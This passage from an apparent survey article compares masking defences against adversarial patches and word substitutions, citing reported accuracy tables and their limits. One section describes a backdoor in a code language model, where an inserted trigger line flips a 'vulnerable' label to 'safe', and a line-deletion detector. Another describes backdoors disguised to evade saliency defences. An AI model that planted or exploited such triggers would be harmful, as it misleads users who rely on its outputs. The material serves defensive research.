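Certified accuracy on clean pictures is lower because the check is stricter, and more labels change under three masks than under two. MRCert was also worse at recovering labels without a certificate, giving the right label for 49.0% of pictures with 32-pixel patches, compared with 62.2% for PatchCURE. Zhou and colleagues assume that every incoming picture is either clean or has one patch within the size limit. Even if that is true, a certificate shows only that the patch did not change the label, which could have been wrong for the original picture.

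### Hiding the most influential parts

A defence can also use the classifier's responses to decide what to hide. If the patch dominates the decision, a method that finds the features that most affect the decision should find the patch, whatever its size. Mehrotra, Bhusal and colleagues (2025), in *Concept-Based Masking*, use a method called CRAFT to break a network's internal activity into "concepts", patterns that recur across pictures of a class. They rank the concepts by how much each affects the output. For a new picture, they take the two most influential concepts for the predicted class and blur the 5% of pixels that activate each one most.

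The experiments used a ResNet-50 on ImageNette, a set of ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes. The accuracy figures for patched images cover only attacks that fooled the undefended network.

| Defence | Clean | 1% patch | 2% patch | 3% patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatchCleanser, reduced | 96.9% | 92.2% | 91.2% | 90.3% |
| Concept-based masking | 97.9% | 94.4% | 96.0% | 95.9% |

The figure for clean images is informative because the defence blurs the most influential regions even when there is no patch. Nearly all the labels stayed the same, so these images had plenty of other evidence for the same class, although blurring may also leave some of a feature intact.

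The gain over PatchCleanser is less convincing. Mehrotra and colleagues cut PatchCleanser's masks from 6 to 3, which they say makes the setups comparable, but fewer masks have to be larger and hide more of the object. In the original experiments, PatchCleanser with a ResNet had a certified accuracy of 94.4% on ImageNette against a 2% patch. The reduced version had a lower accuracy, 91.2%, against one particular attack, although the networks and the selection of pictures differed.

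The defence's accuracy also depends on how many pixels are blurred. Blurring only 1% of the pixels for each concept lowered accuracy against a 1% patch to 61.8% and raised clean accuracy to 99.6%. Blurring 10% gave 95.6% for both. The defence can be used without knowing the patch's size, but its setting must still hide enough of the patch.

The defence also has no certificate. Mehrotra and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who knew about it might design a patch that manipulates the concepts and so escapes the blur, but they leave such adaptive attacks to future work. PatchCleanser avoids this weakness because it tries every mask without first judging where the patch is.

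### Masking salient words

Attacks on text classifiers often replace several words with near-synonyms, so there is no single region to cover. In *Randomized Smoothing with Masked Inference for Adversarially Robust Text Classifications*, Moon, Joty and colleagues (2023) use mask tokens to replace the words with the largest gradients, which they assume are probably the attacker's, and then classify the remaining text. They also mask salient words during training, much as Globerson and Roweis deleted the most useful features.

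The defence, RSMI, also adds random noise to the network's internal activity. When repeated predictions on the masked text do not clearly favour one label, it masks different random selections of the salient words and combines the results.

The table gives accuracy under attack, averaged over three attacks, for the language model RoBERTa.

| Version | Film reviews | News topics |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 8.1% | 51.1% |
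| RSMI without masking at test time | 51.0% | 76.1% |
| RSMI with masking at test time | 77.5% | 81.5% |

On film reviews, masking at test time raised accuracy on altered reviews by 26.5 percentage points and reduced accuracy on unaltered reviews by only 0.3 points. The gain was smaller for news topics.

Some of the gain may come from making attacks harder to carry out rather than from hiding the attacker's words. The attacks choose replacement words based on how the output changes, and random masks make those changes harder to interpret. Masking the most salient words was a weak defence by itself. When Moon and colleagues removed the noise and the random selections and kept only this masking, attacks succeeded 96.6% of the time with one masked word and 80.7% with five. Adding noise gives a mathematical guarantee for small changes inside the network, but nothing ensures that replacing a word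 causes only a small change, so Moon and colleagues describe their validation as empirical.

### A flip as an alarm

A defender can also use a label flip to detect an attack. *Occlusion-based Detection of Trojan-triggering Inputs in Large Language Models of Code* (Hussain, Rabin and colleagues, 2023) does this for models with a backdoor, or trojan. The attacker corrupts the training data so that the model behaves normally until a particular trigger appears in the input, and then gives the answer the attacker chose.

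In one example, a C function allocates memory without checking that the allocation succeeded. A corrupted version of CodeBERT correctly labels the function "vulnerable". After an attacker adds the line `int capacity = 5333;`, which does nothing useful, the model labels the same function "safe". The evidence of the fault is still in the program, and deleting the added line restores the correct label.

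The detection method, OSeqL, deletes one line at a time and records the new label and its score. It then looks for a line whose deletion flips the label and changes the score far more than most other deletions. In the example, the added line was the only outlier. In a second program, two lines stood out, and OSeqL correctly chose the one with the larger effect. The method requires no access to the model's internals.

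Hussain and colleagues tested five models on finding vulnerabilities and on recognising pairs of programs that do the same thing. OSeqL identified more than 90% of the triggers in every model and all of them in three. Its recall was almost 100%, but its average F1 score was 77.5%. Together, these figures imply a precision of roughly 63%, so more than a third of the alarms were false.

False alarms are likely, because an ordinary program can also depend on one salient line. If a single unsafe operation is the main evidence for "vulnerable", deleting it can flip the label just as deleting a trigger does. Even deleting a curly brace can set off an alarm, and OSeqL includes a filter for such cases. A person then has to check each flagged line, for example by looking at whether the rest of the program uses it.

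## The case against masking defences

A masking defence works only if the evidence outside the mask is enough for the right label, and some inputs have very little redundant evidence. Speed-limit signs for 30 and 80, for example, differ only in their digits. A mask large enough to cover a sticker can also cover the digits, leaving only the shape, colours and border, which are the same on both signs.

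### Traffic signs with a mask over the centre

Saxena, Verma and colleagues tested PatchCleanser on the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark, which contains photographs of road signs in 43 classes. They allowed the attacker one square patch covering 2.4% of the picture. They used a small convolutional network for pictures 32 pixels wide and a ResNet-50 for pictures 128 pixels wide.

For the small network, the patch is 5 pixels wide. Each of the 36 masks is 9 pixels wide and hides about 8% of the picture. The masks give 666 combinations when used singly or in pairs. PatchCleanser certifies a picture only if the network labels it correctly under all 666.

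Saxena and colleagues measured the small network's error rate under one mask at a time. It was about 3% with a mask at the border and 50% to 59% with any of the four masks over the centre. None of the 651 speed-limit pictures passed the certification check.

The table gives all the accuracies in per cent. "Mask-aware" refers to the remedy that Saxena and colleagues propose.

| Network | Training | Clean, no defence | Clean, defended | Certified | Patched, no defence | Patched, defended |
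|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network | Normal | 97.9 | 93.8 | 1.7 | 76.1 | 72.8 |
| Small network | Mask-aware | 97.3 | 93.2 | 53.5 | 70.0 | 80.9 |
| ResNet-50 | Normal | 99.2 | 96.1 | 4.8 | 76.6 | 74.6 |
| ResNet-50 | Mask-aware | 97.9 | 93.7 | 60.0 | 80.7 | 85.7 |

With normal training, PatchCleanser made both networks less accurate on patched pictures. The patches had lowered each network's accuracy by only about 22 percentage points, so most of the labels were still right before the defence ran. PatchCleanser then made more right labels wrong by hiding symbols than it corrected by hiding patches.

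PatchCleanser can change the label of a clean sign. Suppose a network labels a 30 sign correctly under every mask except the one over the digits, where it predicts "50". Because that prediction differs from the majority, PatchCleanser combines the mask with every other mask. No second mask can reveal the digits, so the prediction may well stay "50" throughout, in which case PatchCleanser outputs "50". PatchCleanser treats a label that stays the same under every second mask as a sign that the first mask has hidden a patch, but hiding the digits can produce the same pattern. This may explain some of the three to four points of clean accuracy that the defence loses in the table.

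### Training on the defence's own masks

The reply to these results is that the networks had never been trained on masked signs. In mask-aware training, Saxena and colleagues covered every training picture with a random pair of the defence's masks. Half the time, they drew one of the two masks from the 16 inner positions, so the network often had to classify a picture with its centre hidden. They did not change the defence or the check, so the guarantee still holds.

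Certified accuracy rose to 53.5% for the small network and 60.0% for the ResNet-50, while their accuracy on clean pictures with the defence running fell by 0.6 and 2.4 points. The defence also began to help against patches, adding 10.9 points for the small network and 5.0 for the ResNet-50.

Saxena and colleagues report that the training also removed the small network's peak in errors under the central masks. Training could do this only if the masked pictures still contained useful evidence. A mask 9 pixels wide may leave the edges of the digits visible, for example. At least part of the original failure therefore came from undertrained features or from the masks themselves, black squares that the network had not learned to ignore.

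The certified figures do not show whether any speed-limit sign became certifiable. The 651 speed-limit pictures appear to be among the 2,000 test pictures. If so, other signs make up 67% of the test set and could account for the entire 60.0%. Certified accuracy for each class would settle this.

The comparison also probably overstates the gain. Saxena and colleagues' normally trained networks were not trained on images with hidden regions, although PatchCleanser's usual training includes Cutout, which hides part of each training image and greatly raised certified accuracy on house numbers. A network trained with Cutout on traffic signs would have been a fairer baseline.

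The study is a preprint, and the researchers trained each network only once per setting. They used 2,000 of the 12,630 available test pictures and added the patches digitally instead of photographing real stickers. They designed the patches to fool the undefended network, so an attacker who targeted the defence might push accuracy below 80.9% and 85.7%. The certified figures do not have this weakness, because they cover every patch within the size limit.

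### Training on the masks that do most damage

Saha, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Image Classifier Training for Improved Certified Robust Defense against Adversarial Patches*, looked for better training masks than random ones. For each training picture, their method tries all 36 masks and keeps the one that raises the loss most. It then adds each of the other 35 in turn and picks the second mask the same way. This takes 71 runs of the network instead of the 666 needed to try every combination. A faster version, which starts with larger masks to narrow the search, takes 26 runs.

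The table compares the certified accuracy of a ResNet trained in four different ways. The patch covers 3% of the image for ImageNet and 2.4% for the other datasets.

| Masks used in training | ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | House numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cutout, random positions | 50.9% | 77.8% | 55.5% |
| Random pairs of the defence's own masks | 50.3% | 77.1% | 56.7% |
| Masks over the region Grad-CAM marks | 51.1% | 79.6% | 55.8% |
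| Worst-case masks, faster version | 56.6% | 84.3% | 67.5% |

Random pairs of the defence's own masks did no better overall than Cutout. Mask-aware training on traffic signs uses such pairs but favours the centre, so any advantage over Cutout probably comes from that preference. A mask usually does the most damage at the centre of a sign, so favouring the centre approximates a worst-case search with little compute.

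Choosing the region with Grad-CAM helped much less than using the worst-case search. Saha and colleagues suggest that the prediction depends on the mask's long edges as well as on what the mask hides. A saliency map of the intact picture cannot show which edges will mislead the network, but running the network on the masked picture accounts for both effects.

For a vision transformer on ImageNet, worst-case training raised certified accuracy from 58.1% to 62.3% and lowered clean accuracy from 83.1% to 82.0%. The gain on house numbers is less certain than it appears in the table, because Xiang and colleagues had reported 65.3% for a ResNet trained with Cutout and tested with the same patch size. That is almost ten points above Saha and colleagues' baseline and 2.2 points below their result with worst-case masks.

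### When the hidden symbol is the only difference

Saha and colleagues acknowledge that no training can certify a picture if the masks hide the whole object. The same limit applies when they hide only the part that distinguishes two classes. Let x and x′ be pictures of a 30 sign and an 80 sign that differ only in their digits, and let M be a mask that hides the digits. The masked pictures are then identical, so any classifier f gives them the same label:

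f(x under M) = f(x′ under M)

At least one of these labels is wrong, so at most one of the two pictures can pass the check. If 30, 50 and 80 signs are equally common and look identical under M, at most a third of them can pass, and training can only determine which third. If 50 signs were the most common in training, the network would probably learn to label the masked signs "50", so 50 signs could still be certified but 30 and 80 signs could not.

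Smaller masks can help when the symbol is larger than the patch. A mask must be wider than the patch only because the defence tries a limited number of positions. If the defence tried every position in a 32-pixel picture, each mask could be just 5 pixels wide, but it would need 784 masks and have to check 307,720 combinations. Even then, two masks could hide the two most informative parts of the digits.

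If the patch can cover the digits on a speed-limit sign, no defence that uses only the picture can succeed. The attacker can paint "80" over "30", and the result is a picture of an 80 sign.

### Steering the mask onto genuine evidence

PatchCleanser's masks have fixed positions. If a defence instead hides the parts of a picture that appear most influential, an attacker may be able to change which parts those are. The defence could then hide the dog's face and leave the attacker's patch in view.

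Hiding influential parts of an image lowers accuracy even without an attacker. When Mehrotra and colleagues blurred the strongest 10% of pixels for each concept, clean accuracy fell from 97.0% with one concept to 91.2% with five. Their test used ten easily distinguished classes, and accuracy could fall much further for signs that differ only in a few digits. They also warn that the concepts may not faithfully represent how the network classifies images, in which case the blur could miss the attacker's patch.

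Noppel, Peter and Wressnegger (2022), in *Backdooring Explainable Machine Learning*, directly tested a misdirected mask. They assumed an attacker who controls training and can plant a backdoor. Their altered network gives the attacker's chosen label when a small trigger appears, but its saliency map looks the same as it would without one. In one example, the map still highlighted a dog's head while the network labelled the picture "automobile".

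They ran this attack on CIFAR-10 pictures against Februus, a defence that cuts out the region Grad-CAM highlights and fills the gap with a generative network. Februus reduced the success rate of an ordinary backdoor from 100% to 6.6%. The disguised backdoor's success rate stayed at 100%, because Februus replaced genuine content and left the trigger in place. Februus also lowered accuracy on clean pictures, by about seven points with the ordinary backdoor and about eight with the disguised one.

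The same attack also worked against SentiNet, which pastes the highlighted region onto other pictures to see whether their labels change. A detector based on SentiNet's measurements separated triggered pictures from clean ones with at least 97% accuracy when the backdoor was ordinary, but at most 66.4% when it was disguised. Guessing would give 50%. *SentiNet* (2018) had considered attackers who try to shrink or enlarge its masks and expected them to gain little, but those attackers could change only the patch.

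An attacker who can only add a patch seems to have a harder task than one who controls training. *Jujutsu* (2021) describes a defence that finds a suspect region with a saliency map, hides it and fills the gap. Its developers designed patches to change the label while looking unimportant on the map. The success rate fell from 99% against undefended networks to 4.9% on average against the defence. A patch must influence the network strongly to change the label, and in an unaltered network it is hard to stop that influence from showing on the map.

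This result is limited because the developers shortened the search for patches to save time. One patch still took about 18 days, compared with an estimated 540 for the full procedure. An attacker with more computing power might find better patches. The defence also needs to hide enough of the region it finds. Patches designed to survive masking succeeded 28% to about 60% of the time when the defence hid half of the suspect pixels, but almost never when it hid three quarters.

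Results for other defences are mixed. *Defending Adversarial Patches via Joint Region Localizing and Inpainting* (2023) reports that a saliency-based masking defence lost much of its accuracy on traffic signs once the attack took the defence into account. Accuracy could have fallen either because the mask moved onto genuine evidence or because it missed the patch. A patch could also steer Mehrotra and colleagues' blur onto the object, but this is an untested inference.

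A defence can limit the damage from a misplaced mask if it measures influence exactly. *PatchGuard* (2020) uses networks that add up class evidence from small windows of the picture, and it masks the window with the most evidence for a class. Let t be the evidence for a wrong class outside the patch, e the evidence the attacker adds and e′ the evidence in the masked window. After masking, the wrong class scores

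t + e − e′

If the defence masks a genuine window instead of the patch, that window must contain at least as much evidence as the patch. Then e is no greater than e′, and the wrong class scores at most t.

For example, suppose the clean parts of a picture give the wrong class, "ball", a score of 4, and 3 of that comes from one window. A patch that adds 2 escapes the mask, but the mask then removes the 3, which leaves "ball" with 3. If the patch adds 5, the mask covers it and "ball" goes back to 4. The attacker therefore cannot raise "ball" above 4 by steering the mask. However, the true class can still lose most of its score if its evidence is mostly in one window, because the attacker can put the patch there.

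### When labels need not compete

All these defences protect a classifier that must choose one label. *PatchDEMUX* (Jacob, Xiang and Mittal, 2025) considers networks that list every object in a picture. It treats each label as a separate yes/no question and applies a single-label defence, here PatchCleanser, to each answer.

When a network decides on each label separately, a label no longer has to outscore the others. Hiding the dog's face can make the network miss the dog, but losing that evidence cannot by itself make it report a ball. The mask can still act as evidence, as Jain and colleagues found with networks of this kind.

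The table gives average precision, which summarises precision across recall levels, for a vision transformer and a patch covering about 2% of the picture.

| Pictures | Clean, no defence | Clean, defended | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| MS-COCO, 80 classes | 91.1% | 85.3% | 44.9% |
| PASCAL VOC, 20 classes | 96.1% | 92.6% | 56.0% |

The certified figures are higher because a single patch can be in only one place. Jacob and colleagues give the example of a picture with a dog, a bicycle and people, none of which passes PatchCleanser's check. A patch in the bottom left corner could make the network miss the dog or the bicycle, but only a patch near the top could make it miss the people. No single position threatens all three labels, so the network must find at least one of them. Counting the labels at risk from each patch position, instead of adding up all the failures, raised certified average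 precision on MS-COCO from 41.8% to 44.9%.

Masking defences can still miss small objects, even in pictures nobody has attacked. If one mask hides a whole dog and nothing else in the picture suggests a dog, the classifier's output under that mask is "no", and no second mask can change it to "yes". Under PatchCleanser's rule, the defence then reports no dog. Jacob and colleagues attribute the weak certified results on MS-COCO partly to its many small objects.

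Separate labels would let the network answer "no" to every speed limit when a sign's digits are hidden, whereas an ordinary classifier has to name one. The network still could not tell whether the sign means 30 or 80. A car that misses a sign may be safer than one that acts on the wrong limit, but the attack would still succeed if its goal was to make the car ignore the sign.

### Checks before deployment

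Developers can find many of these failures without simulating an attack by running clean pictures under every mask and counting how often the label flips at each position, separately for each class. The masks should have the same size and filler as in the defence, and the test should include pairs of masks, since a label can stay the same under either mask alone but flip under both. Overall accuracy is a poor substitute for this test. The small traffic-sign network was 93.8% accurate on clean pictures with the defence running, yet PatchCleanser could certify only 1.7% of them.

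Recording the new label also helps. If 30 signs turn into other speed limits under a central mask, the mask has probably hidden the digits. If many different signs turn into the same unrelated class, the filler is more likely the cause, and a different filler or training on masked pictures may help. Developers should look especially for wrong labels that stay the same under every second mask, because PatchCleanser can output these on clean pictures. The new label also helps them judge how serious an error is, since mistaking a 30 sign for an 80 sign is usually more dangerous than the reverse.

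Another option is to abstain when the masks disagree. *Minority Reports Defense* (2020) uses masks large enough that several neighbouring ones each hide any patch completely, and it treats a group of matching labels that differ from the rest as a sign of attack. Abstaining requires less of the classifier than recovering the right label. Suppose the network labels a clean picture correctly under each single mask. On a patched copy, at least one mask hides the patch and gives the right label, so if all the masks agree, the label they share must be right. Developers then need to check only the 36 single masks for each picture instead of 666 combinations.

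On traffic signs, the normally trained network would abstain far too often. Its error rate was up to 59% under a central mask and about 3% under a border mask, so it would give different labels under the two masks on at least 56% of clean signs. Training on masked pictures should reduce this figure. An attacker could still force the system to abstain by adding a patch that changes the label, so developers also need to decide what the system does when it abstains, such as wait for another camera frame or ask a person.
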